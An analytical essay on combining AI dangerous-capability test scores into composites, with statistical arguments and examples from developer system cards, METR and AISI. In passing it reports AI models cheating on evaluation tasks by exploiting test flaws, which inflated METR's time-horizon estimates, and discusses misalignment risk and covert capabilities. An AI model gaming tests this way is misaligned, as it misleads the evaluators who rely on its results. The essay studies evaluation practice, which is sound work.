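The arithmetic mean gives a point the same weight on every input. Model A leads model B by 0.3 on two inputs and trails by 0.5 on the third, so A has the higher mean. The mean is the chance that a model succeeds if someone picks one of the three parts at random and asks it to do only that part, which is probably not what an attacker would want.

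The product is the chance of getting through all three parts if failures on them are independent, though the steps of real attacks often aren't independent. With the product, doubling one input makes up for halving another. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product, so it ranks models in the same order as the product but keeps the result on the scale of the original scores.

The minimum allows no substitution at all. Raising A's knowledge from 0.9 to 1 would leave its score at 0.1.

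If the developer improves A's tool use from 0.1 to 0.6, the arithmetic mean rises by about a quarter, from 0.63 to 0.80, while the product rises sixfold, from 0.081 to 0.486. Someone who followed only the mean would see a fairly ordinary update, although the share of the model's attacks that succeed had risen from about 8 percent to about 49 percent.

### When a person supplies the missing input

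So far the model has worked alone. Suppose instead that a human user handles the tool-use part and succeeds 90 percent of the time. The products are then

Model A: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

Model B: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.324

and A is more than twice as dangerous as B. The user doesn't need to be an expert for the order to change. A user who gets through that part only 27 percent of the time is enough to bring A level with B, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.27 is about 0.22, which is what B achieves alone.

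The minimum has the same problem. An evaluator who applied it to the models alone would score A at 0.1 and B at 0.6, and might well decide that A needed fewer safeguards. That decision would be a mistake if attackers can use the tools themselves.

The minimum also gives the wrong order if the three scores describe alternatives. Suppose they are the chances of breaking into a network by three independent routes. An attacker who tries all three fails only if every route fails, so the chance of success is 1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.99 for A and 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94 for B.

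The right rule therefore depends on the threat scenario. To choose it, the evaluator needs information that isn't in the component scores: which inputs the task requires, which of them the attacker already has, and whether the attacker can work around any that are missing.

### Why no set of weights protects a critical component

A short proof in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) shows that giving the critical component a larger weight does not fix the weighted average. The paper is purely theoretical and is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the proof applies to weighted averages of anything.

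Consider a weighted average in which the critical component has weight w < 1 and the other weights add up to 1 − w. A system that scores 0 on the critical component and 1 on everything else averages 1 − w. A second system scores b on everything, so it averages b. If b is above 0 and below 1 − w, the first system ranks higher although it is worse on the critical component. Even when w is 0.9, the first system averages 0.10 and ranks above one that scores 0.05 on everything.

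Lonkar argues that evaluators can use composites to rank systems that have already met every critical requirement, but shouldn't use them to decide whether a system meets those requirements. For that decision, the paper proposes separate *gates*. Each gate sets a maximum error rate, which the evaluator compares with the upper end of a confidence interval for the system's error rate instead of the observed rate.

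The difference is large in small samples. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on its probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten runs of the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on its success rate is 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate was below 1 percent, at the same confidence, would require 299 failures in a row.

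Gates also seem useful for evaluating dangerous capabilities, though this is an inference, since Lonkar doesn't discuss them. An attack fails if any necessary part fails, so an evaluator can use a gate to rule out a scenario by showing that the model falls short on one necessary input, provided the attacker can't get that input elsewhere. This reverses the gate's use for a document reader, which is accepted only if every critical part works. In the example, A's tool-use score of 0.1 is a good reason not to worry much about A acting alone, but it doesn't reduce the concern about a skilled user working with A.

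### The argument for scoring by the weakest link

*Position*, a 2026 paper by Sankalp Gilda and Shlok Gilda with the same short title as two papers discussed earlier, argues that safety-critical evaluations should use the minimum score by default. Their example is a language model that scores 0.92 on reasoning, 0.41 on factuality, 0.95 on fluency and 0.88 on coherence. The average of 0.79 makes the model look competent, even though it often gets facts wrong.

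The argument depends on distinguishing *serial* from *parallel* qualities. Two qualities are serial when failure on one undermines the other. For example, a coherent falsehood is still false, so coherence can't make up for poor factuality. Qualities are parallel when their failures are independent, as with a model's performance in English and in Spanish. Gilda and Gilda say that when qualities are serial, overall reliability can't exceed the reliability of the weakest one.

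They allow evaluators to use rules other than the minimum but ask them to state their choice. They place aggregation rules on a scale of pessimism from 0 for the maximum to 1 for the minimum, with the arithmetic mean at 0.5. In the three-input example, a rule only slightly more pessimistic than the mean changes the ranking. If the score blends the mean and the minimum, B overtakes A once the minimum has a weight of just over 6 percent, which is about 0.53 on their scale.

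Reporting only the pessimism value isn't quite enough, though, because different rules can share it. The mean and the median of three scores both have a pessimism of 0.5 under this definition, but A's mean is 0.63 and its median is 0.9. An evaluator would have to publish the whole rule for combining the scores.

To show that the choice matters in practice, Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 models on ten tests from the public HELM leaderboard, once by mean and once by minimum. The two rankings correlated at 0.89, but their top fives had no model in common, and one model moved 21 places. In a smaller comparison of 22 models on five tests, the two rankings shared four of their top five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth by mean to twelfth by minimum because it scored 0.28 in competition mathematics.

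This is good evidence that the two rules disagree about the best models, but weaker evidence that the minimum identifies the weakness that matters. The lowest scores that Gilda and Gilda mention in the larger comparison are for translation, at about 0.26. Those scores measure word overlap with a reference translation, and even good translations often score far below 1. A ranking by minimum may therefore be largely a ranking by translation score. Ranking by minimum only makes sense if a score of 0.26 means roughly the same thing on every test. The arithmetic mean is less sensitive to this problem because one test with low scores can't determine the result by itself.

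The argument for using the minimum also concerns trust in a system's quality, where too high a score does more harm than too low a score. For a dangerous capability, underestimating the model is the worse mistake. The minimum is still cautious when a model works alone, needs all three inputs and has only one attempt, because its chance of success can't exceed its lowest component score, however the failures are related. For A, that limit is 0.1, slightly above the 0.081 chance of success if the failures are independent. If a user can supply an input or choose another route, the chance of success can exceed the model's lowest score.

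### Fitting one ability to separate inputs

A different mistake is to treat separate components as signs of one latent ability and then estimate how strongly that ability predicts harm. Researchers can measure the resulting error in simulations, where they know the true answer because they generated the data.

MacKenzie, Podsakoff and Jarvis (2005), working on organisational research, generated artificial data from formative models and then fitted reflective models to them. This mismatch inflated unstandardised coefficients by as much as 400 percent when the misspecified construct was a cause, and made them up to 80 percent too small when it was an outcome.

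Errors of that size can come partly from the choice of units. If four standardised components correlate with each other at 0.5 and are equally related to an outcome, a factor measured in the units of one component has a slope five times as large as that of the components' sum, an increase of 400 percent. The factor's correlation with the outcome, which doesn't depend on units, is only 12 percent higher than the sum's.

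The correlation can still be badly wrong when the components have less in common. Suppose three inputs correlate at 0.2 with one another, each correlates at 0.35 with success in a simulated attack, and the true construct is simply their sum. Its correlation with success is

(3 × 0.35) / √(3 + 6 × 0.2) = 0.51

A researcher who fits a one-factor model instead gets a loading of √0.2 for each input and a correlation between the factor and success of

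0.35 / √0.2 = 0.78

The researcher would report that capability explains 61 percent of the variance in attack success, when it actually explains 26 percent. The reflective model treats whatever the inputs don't share as measurement error and corrects for it. Here there is no such error, because what is specific to knowledge or tool use is part of the construct. With equal correlations like these, the correction inflates the correlation between capability and attack success by a factor of 1/√α, where α is Cronbach's alpha, so the inflation grows as the inputs become less alike.

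The fit statistics would not reveal the problem, because the one-factor model reproduces every correlation in this example exactly. In *Worse Than Measurement Error*, Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2020) emphasise that the bias can be severe even when the fit is perfect. They conclude that researchers need theoretical as well as statistical grounds for a measurement model.

They also fitted both kinds of model to thousands of simulated populations in which an outside variable influenced the components and the construct influenced an outcome. The factor model's estimates changed depending on whether the analysis included the outside variable, the outcome or both, while the composite model's stayed the same. In other simulated populations, the components influenced one another in a network, somewhat as in the mutualism theory of intelligence. The factor model fitted these badly, but its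 estimate of the total effect passing through the construct was only slightly too high and about as accurate as the composite model's. Neither good nor bad fit therefore reliably indicates how biased a model's estimates are.

Composites aren't always the better choice, because real component scores contain error and a composite doesn't correct for it. In the earlier example of three inputs that correlate at 0.2, if each test has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 20 percent of its variance is noise, the observed sum's correlation with success is about 8 percent too low and the factor's is 53 percent too high. But if the true inputs correlate at 0.8 and the tests have a reliability of 0.5, the sum's correlation is 15 percent too low and the factor's is only 4 percent too high. The reflective model is false in both cases, but in the second it gives the more accurate estimate.

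### Errors in the other coefficients

In *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, the economists Millimet and Paloyo (2026) show that an imperfect index can distort conclusions about other variables in the same analysis. Their main result is that no linear index can guarantee correct estimates of every coefficient in a multiple regression, even with unlimited data. This holds whether the underlying construct is reflective or formative.

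An example shows how this could mislead an AI evaluator. Suppose attack success equals 0.2 times knowledge plus 0.8 times tool use, where the two inputs are standardised and uncorrelated. Developers differ in how much they train their models on tool-use tasks. The amount of training correlates at 0.5 with tool use, is unrelated to knowledge, and affects attack success only by improving tool use. The evaluator regresses attack success on the amount of training and an index that weights the two inputs equally.

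The coefficient on training is 0.17 with equal weights, but it would be zero if the index had the right weights. The evaluator would conclude that training on tools makes models more dangerous in some way that their capability scores don't capture, and might start looking for a mechanism that doesn't exist.

Statistical weights don't necessarily help. Millimet and Paloyo give an example with two tests of the same latent variable, one much noisier than the other. With a variance of 1 for the latent variable and error variances of 0.5 and 4, the first principal component weights the less noisy test at 0.26 and the noisier one at 0.97, because it gives more weight to tests with more variance, even when that variance is error. The best weights for predicting the latent variable are 0.62 and 0.08. Standardising the tests first greatly reduces the problem, but the noisier test still gets too much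 weight.

The one exception to their warning is an index that defines the construct, such as a poverty score whose weights are set by law, because there is no separate true value to compare it with. A developer could define a danger score this way, but the score might still be a poor guide to how much harm a model could help to cause.

### Testing whether a sum carries the effects of its parts

Researchers can partly check this if they have an end-to-end outcome. Schuberth, Schamberger and colleagues (2025), in *The Sum Score Model*, ask whether a sum *fully transmits* the effects of its components, meaning that a component has no further relation to the outcome once the sum is known. For a sum S, an outcome z and each component yᵢ, full transmission requires

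cov(yᵢ, z) = cov(yᵢ, S) × cov(S, z) / Var(S)

Suppose knowledge, planning and tool use are uncorrelated and standardised, and they correlate with attack success at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. If they were related to success only through their sum, each would correlate with it at (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.3. The sum therefore overstates the importance of knowledge and understates that of tool use. It explains 27 percent of the variance in success, while the three separate scores explain 41 percent.

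Researchers usually add up the scores and analyse only the total. Schuberth and colleagues point out that this makes the test impossible, because the components are no longer in the analysis. Readers of a leaderboard that publishes only an average can't run the test either.

An older method keeps the components and can test their effects on an outcome, but it can't model how other variables affect the sum. The newer model can do both, so a researcher could use it to check whether extra biology training had raised all the components or only knowledge. It can also allow for random error in the component scores.

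The gap between 27 and 41 percent would be unmistakable with 200 AI models, but a gap of that size would appear by chance about 18 percent of the time with only 20. A sum that passed the test with 20 models might therefore still be a poor summary.

A more basic limitation is that the test detects only straight-line relations. Suppose the three inputs vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and success is their product. Each input then has the same covariance with success, so the sum passes the test perfectly and explains 73 percent of the variance in success. Yet the sum still ranks model A above model B, although A succeeds less than half as often. An evaluator who suspects that an input is indispensable needs to examine models with uneven scores or compare average success at different combinations of inputs.

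### When a single score loses little

If one model is at least as good as another on every component and better on some, the mean, the product and the minimum will never rank it lower. These rules can rank two models in opposite orders only when each model leads on at least one component. A headline score can therefore be quite reliable for comparing a model with its clearly weaker predecessor, but it is much less reliable for comparing two developers' models that have different strengths.

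Strong correlations also make the choice of weights less important. For example, suppose two indices combine the same three standardised components, one with equal weights and the other with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the components are uncorrelated, the two indices correlate at 0.85. If the components correlate at 0.8, close to the average Krakauer found across five AI benchmarks, the indices correlate at 0.99. Evaluators would then gain little from debating the weights, at least for ranking ordinary models.

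*Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling* (Reise et al., 2013) examines several indices of whether data are "unidimensional enough" to avoid excessive bias. One of them, *omega hierarchical*, is the share of the variance in a total score that comes from the general factor.

In the earlier example, two biology tests and two software tests correlated at 0.7 within each subject and 0.4 across subjects. If the general factor affects all four tests equally, it accounts for 64% of the variance in the total score (an omega hierarchical of 0.64), and the other 36% comes from something else. If the correlation across subjects were 0.65, the general factor would account for 87%, and the total score would lose little information about how models differ overall.

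But a high value describes only the models in the sample, and developers can deliberately build exceptions. O'Brien and colleagues did so by filtering biology texts out of the training data, which left general performance almost unchanged. An average of mostly general tests would be almost the same for the filtered and unfiltered models.

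## How developers, evaluators and regulators report dangerous capabilities

Averages of this kind are common on public leaderboards but rare in the documents that developers publish to justify releasing a model. For their latest models, OpenAI and Anthropic assess each domain, such as biology or cybersecurity, separately. They report a level for each domain or whether the model has crossed a threshold, and neither gives a single numerical danger score. The UK's AISI also mostly publishes its test results separately.

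Thresholds are standard across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks from AI. These policies typically specify capability or risk thresholds and the measures the developer will take to reduce the risk. Nobody seems to have counted how often each way of reporting danger is used, but single danger scores appear to come mostly from outside researchers.

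A developer that assigns a level such as "High" has to reduce many test results to one word, even though the level looks less like a composite than a score of 60 does.

### Four biology tests and one level

OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesizes that a main obstacle for novices is practical laboratory knowledge, especially troubleshooting, and reports four tests of it.

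| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Three of the four adjusted scores are above their thresholds, and OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High, as a precaution. OpenAI doesn't state how many tests a model has to pass for that level, so this was a judgement, and one failed test didn't rule the level out.

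The number of tests Astra passes depends on how the evaluator scores refusals, and without the adjustment it passes only two. On the tacit-knowledge test, its scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers out of 60. Excluding the refusals would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, so Astra passes that test under either correction.

The count also depends on the experts whose scores set the thresholds. On both protocol tests, the cut-off is the 80th percentile of expert performance. Astra's unadjusted scores on the two tests are similar, but it fails the one with published protocols, because the experts did much better on it, and passes the other. One cut-off is based on 19 experts and the other on 12. With 12 experts, the scores of two or three people largely determine the cut-off.

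OpenAI doesn't discuss measurement models, but its reasoning fits a reflective model fairly well. If all four tests measure one troubleshooting ability, a single miss could be due to noise or a demanding threshold. If repairing published protocols were a separate, essential input, the miss would deserve more attention. Even then, a model that scores below the 80th percentile of experts could still be quite useful to a novice.

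The company is considering retiring the last two tests in the table because models may have become too good at them. Retiring them would leave one pass and one fail, and "High" would keep its meaning only under the reflective reading.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. OpenAI used four tests of biological design, such as predicting how a mutation changes what a protein does. Astra fell short on all four, so OpenAI didn't treat it as Critical.

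Outside experts consulted by OpenAI about this level also listed creative ideas, laboratory and operational assistance, and laboratory automation among the obstacles. The four tests cover only design, so a shortfall in design alone was enough to rule out the level.

That is reasonable if an attacker can't get the design elsewhere. But the definition includes experts, some of whom may already be good at design and need help with the laboratory work instead. The gate is also unreliable if its thresholds are wrong. OpenAI based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says they were difficult to set. OpenAI doesn't state what it would have concluded if Astra had passed one of the four.

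### The Critical level in cybersecurity

OpenAI's rule for cybersecurity rates a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The rule works as a maximum rather than an average, so a model that fails one condition can still be Critical.

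The rule doesn't specify which test results satisfy a condition. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level, based on test results and expert assessments. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the level on 1 September. Being unable to rule out a level and confirming it are different standards of proof, and a reader who sees only "Critical" can't tell which one the developer applied.

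The best evidence came from whole tasks. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. OpenAI reports that after 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. After 12 more hours, it had one for the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's access.

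These results match the definition much better than a set of component scores would. But the first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and these results cover only two. Irregular used Astra to find unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Irregular's challenges may have been harder, or OpenAI's setup, which allowed Astra up to 64 helper agents, may have helped it perform better. Someone had to decide that the successes outweighed the failures, and the system card doesn't explain how they did so.

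Some individual cyber scores are composites too. ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, gives credit for up to 16 intermediate achievements per flaw. ExploitGym gives no credit unless the model gets its own code running on the target. A model that reached 8 of the 16 achievements for every flaw but never ran its own code would score 50 percent under ExploitBench's rule and 0 under ExploitGym's.

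In a third domain, AI self-improvement, OpenAI found Astra below High. The company thus rates one model Critical, High and below High in three domains, and does not combine the ratings. Together they already form a profile, although each rating summarizes the tests behind it.

### Disqualifying weaknesses

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as meeting the CB-1 threshold, which concerns making known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. The model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" for CB-2. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

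Failing one component can keep a model below a dangerous-capability threshold, however well it does elsewhere. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to company policies, reports that Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold so that a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. If the threshold requires end-to-end substitution, strong average performance isn't enough, because a model that can't do one essential part of a specialist's job can't replace the specialist.

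The comparison with Mythos 5.1 is also an inference. If an older model is below a threshold and the new one is no better on any necessary component, the new one is below it too. Overall similarity wouldn't justify that conclusion, because a model could match its predecessor on average and still have overcome the one weakness that kept the predecessor below the threshold. Anthropic provides the additional information needed by stating that several of the weaknesses remain.

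Opus 5.5's developer uses an overall outcome to assess the model's capability in AI research and development. It says the model is "far from substituting" for its researchers and engineers, and that its internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of development. This avoids weighting coding, planning and experimental skill, though it is hard to know how fast a company would have moved without its own models.

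Critics want clearer evidence for such judgements. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of an earlier system card, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are saturated, so the company is "going on vibes". The concern is fair, but a formula applied to the same saturated tests couldn't separate the models either.

A risk level can also change for reasons unrelated to a model's abilities. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of Fable 5 as very low. By September, the company's overall assessment was "low". The reason seems to be greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic mentions in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A reader who plotted the levels over time might mistake that uncertainty for a measured change in the models.

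Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its "low" rating for misalignment risk on eight main claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Some claims provide a backup if others are wrong. For example, the report states that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but that if it has, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. Readers can dispute one claim and see how that affects the conclusion, which they couldn't do if the report gave only the rating.

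### Task length as a single scale

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work independently, uses a number that is easier to picture. Its *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. The calculation resembles the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human working time in place of a question's difficulty:

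P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.7 should complete 89 percent of one-hour tasks and 11 percent of 64-hour tasks. Its horizon for succeeding 80 percent of the time would be about 2 hours, so the reported horizon depends on the success rate the evaluator chooses.

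Measuring models by time horizon assumes that longer tasks are harder and that a single quantity determines how long a task a model can complete. A task might take ten hours because it involves a lot of routine work or because it needs one rare insight, and both would get the same difficulty rating. The horizon can still be a useful summary, but it doesn't show which of these kinds of task a model can do.

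METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The time horizon is the length of task that a model is estimated to complete 50 percent of the time. It is higher if the cheating runs count as successes than if they count as failures. A few such runs can change the estimate greatly when a model already completes most of the long tasks.

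The right figure depends on what it is meant to measure. A model that gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test hasn't shown that it can do ten hours of work without such exploits, so the lowest figure seems best for predicting how useful the model would be to an employer. An attacker could benefit from a shortcut, but only if it also worked outside the test. Anyone who quotes 270 hours as a measure of danger is assuming that it does.

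AISI has applied the same idea to cybersecurity. Its May 2026 report gives a cyber time horizon alongside results from its simulated networks. The network results help readers avoid reading too much into the time horizon. A horizon estimated from narrow tasks alone would probably not have revealed DeepSeek V4-Pro's weaker performance in the 32-step attack.

### A single score for the European Code

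The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria.

The Code prioritises four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out that the Act doesn't specify which technical tests provide good evidence about these risks. They built a public index that scores 18 models on the four risks using 19 existing benchmarks. The researchers devised its formula, which has no legal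 force, and they say the index doesn't measure legal compliance.

The index gives each developer a letter grade and a score from 0 to 100, where higher means safer. The published overall scores equal the plain average of the four risk scores, so a point on manipulation counts as much as a point on weapons. xAI and Z.ai have almost identical overall scores, 59.6 and 59.3, and both get a C+. But xAI scores higher than Z.ai on cyber offence (71.2 to 61.1) and lower on manipulation (41.4 to 48.1). A government agency worried about hacking would find the cyber offence scores much more useful than the grade.

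The dashboard also lets users include a model's general capability, using the formula

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score and c is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines general benchmarks. When w is 0, only safe behaviour counts. When w is 1, only general capability counts, and the least capable model gets the best score.

Suppose a strong, careful model has s = 80 and c = 60, and a weak, careless one has s = 50 and c = 20.

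| w | Strong, careful model | Weak, careless model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 63 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 |

The order changes when w reaches about 0.40. No test result can show whether 0.40 is too high or too low, because w expresses how much safe behaviour someone would want in return for less capability. Emmerson and colleagues are right to leave that choice visible, and a dashboard with a movable slider makes it clearer to readers than a fixed ranking would.

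The form of the equation matters as much as w. With w at 0.5, a model scores well only if it has both a good safety score and low capability. But if harm requires a model that is both able and willing to cause it, either safety or low capability should be enough to keep the risk low. A perfectly safe model with c = 80 gets only 45, and a completely unsafe model with no capability gets 0, the worst possible score. The formula makes more sense if users doubt the safety tests, because a very capable model would be dangerous if it stopped behaving well.

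General capability is also only a rough proxy for dangerous capability. thezvi reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, slightly above Fable 5's 161, but couldn't chain many exploits together as Mythos 5 could. He says this is partly because Anthropic chose not to train Opus 5 on cyber tasks. A formula that used the general score would not lower Opus 5's danger rating to reflect this.

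The dashboard's other main setting lets users choose between average and worst-case scores. The researchers gave each model every test item in four rewordings and one longer simulated scenario. The worst-case setting takes the lowest of the five results for each item and averages these across items. A model that behaves safely in only four of the five versions of an item would score 80 for that item on average and 0 in the worst case. Switching to the worst case lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

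Some of that fall may come from rewordings that changed the original harm. A human rater judged that 83 percent of a sample of rewordings preserved it. If each of an item's five versions had an independent 17 percent chance of changing the harm, about 61 percent of items would include at least one altered version, which could determine the item's worst-case score.

### What a headline is for

The best-known argument for reporting a headline result is that safety policies need triggers. Stelling and colleagues recommend "if-then" rules, which require protections of a set strength once a measurable indicator of risk reaches a set value. To apply such a rule, a developer has to say clearly whether the model has reached that value. Publishing charts without a conclusion doesn't commit the developer to act.

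The review found that most frameworks still fell far short of this. All 12 developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe". California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but a court would probably struggle to establish that a company had exceeded a threshold that was never defined.

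But a trigger doesn't require a score. A yes-or-no rule could require stronger safeguards if a model passes any two of four tests, or if it completes one whole attack. OpenAI's either-or rule for cybersecurity has this form. So the argument is a reason to publish a clear decision rule, but not a reason for or against turning the profile into one number first.

A single scale does help estimate how often tests will miss a dangerous AI system. In Bova and colleagues' mathematical model, if tests detect danger at a constant rate of *k* per unit, the probability that none detects danger beyond a threshold is e^(−*kd*) for a system *d* units past it. If *k* is 1, the tests miss a system one unit past the threshold 37 percent of the time and one two units past it 14 percent of the time. A regulator could use this to decide how large a safety margin to require, but the calculation has no clear meaning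 if danger can't be put on one scale.

Headline scores are also easier for the public to read, although evidence on how well people understand them is limited. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard. Twenty reported understanding what the score meant, but only 10 reported understanding what it didn't represent. The participants rated their own understanding and weren't a random sample, so the figures may be too favourable. Still, they suggest that people can feel confident about a score without knowing its limits.

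### Different units and a common one

Jin and colleagues argue most directly for reporting a profile of separate scores. FUSE reports knowledge in logits (the units of ability in the Rasch model), defence in rubric marks, and refusals as a proportion. The researchers argue that adding these scores would be meaningless, so evaluators should compare models on each score separately.

They are right that the raw numbers shouldn't be added, since a logit plus a proportion is no more informative than a temperature plus a weight. Putting every score on a scale from 0 to 100 makes the addition possible, but it doesn't justify treating a point of knowledge as equal to a point of defence.

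The reply is that a model of how harm happens can provide a common unit. An ability measured in logits implies a probability of answering a given question correctly, and Jin and colleagues themselves combine two entries of the profile to calculate expected harm. Stelling and colleagues similarly want developers to state the risk they accept as a probability and severity of harm.

Suppose a model gives correct advice on a critical step 80 percent of the time, an attacker gets past its safeguards in 10 percent of attempts, and correct advice raises the attacker's chance of finishing by 2 percentage points. If these figures hold independently, then in 1,000 attempts the model would add

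1,000 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 1.6

successful attacks. Knowledge, defence and usefulness now contribute to one number with a clear meaning, and nobody had to invent weights.

The inputs to this calculation are hard to find. A defence score of 70 out of 100 doesn't show how often a determined attacker succeeds, so someone would have to measure that separately. The 2-percentage-point effect is even harder to establish, because the laboratory trial with novices was consistent with effects from −9 to +6 points. If the true effect is 6 points, the calculation gives 4.8 extra attacks instead of 1.6, and if it is zero or negative, there are none.

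The incommensurable-units argument allows a single number in principle, but only if it is calculated with a risk model. At present, the risk model would often produce a range too wide to rank two similar AI models. In that situation, Jin and colleagues' profile is the better choice because it includes only what they measured.

### What would justify one number

Before publishing the 1.6, an evaluator would have to say whose attacks it covers, because the figure for novices working with a chatbot would be wrong for a trained team with its own software tools. The evaluator would also have to name any input the attack requires and say whether the attacker might get it elsewhere. OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical do part of this by distinguishing novices from experts.

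Evaluators have to set and publish the rule for combining results before testing, including how it counts refusals and cheating. OpenAI's count of passed biology tests is three or two depending on how refusals are counted, and METR's time horizon changes by a factor of 25 depending on how cheating is counted. If an evaluator chose the rule after seeing the results, readers couldn't rule out that the evaluator had picked it to get a particular result.

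The composite score should then predict how well models carry out whole attacks. Ideally, the evaluator would show that models with higher scores complete more of these attacks, and that the component scores add little to the prediction once the composite score is known. AISI's ranges and the browser test measure the right kind of outcome, but there are still too few such tests, covering too few models, for a convincing check.

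Reports should list the components of a composite score next to it, with their uncertainty. Stelling and colleagues show that this is practical. They gave each company's safety framework a single percentage, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, but also published all 780 underlying scores and the reasons for each, so readers who disagree with the weights can calculate a different total.

Comparing results over time requires some overlap between old and new tests. For Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three earlier tests for the Critical level in biology and introduced three new ones, but reported results on the retired tests one last time. Readers therefore have one model's results on both sets to help them judge whether the new set is stricter.
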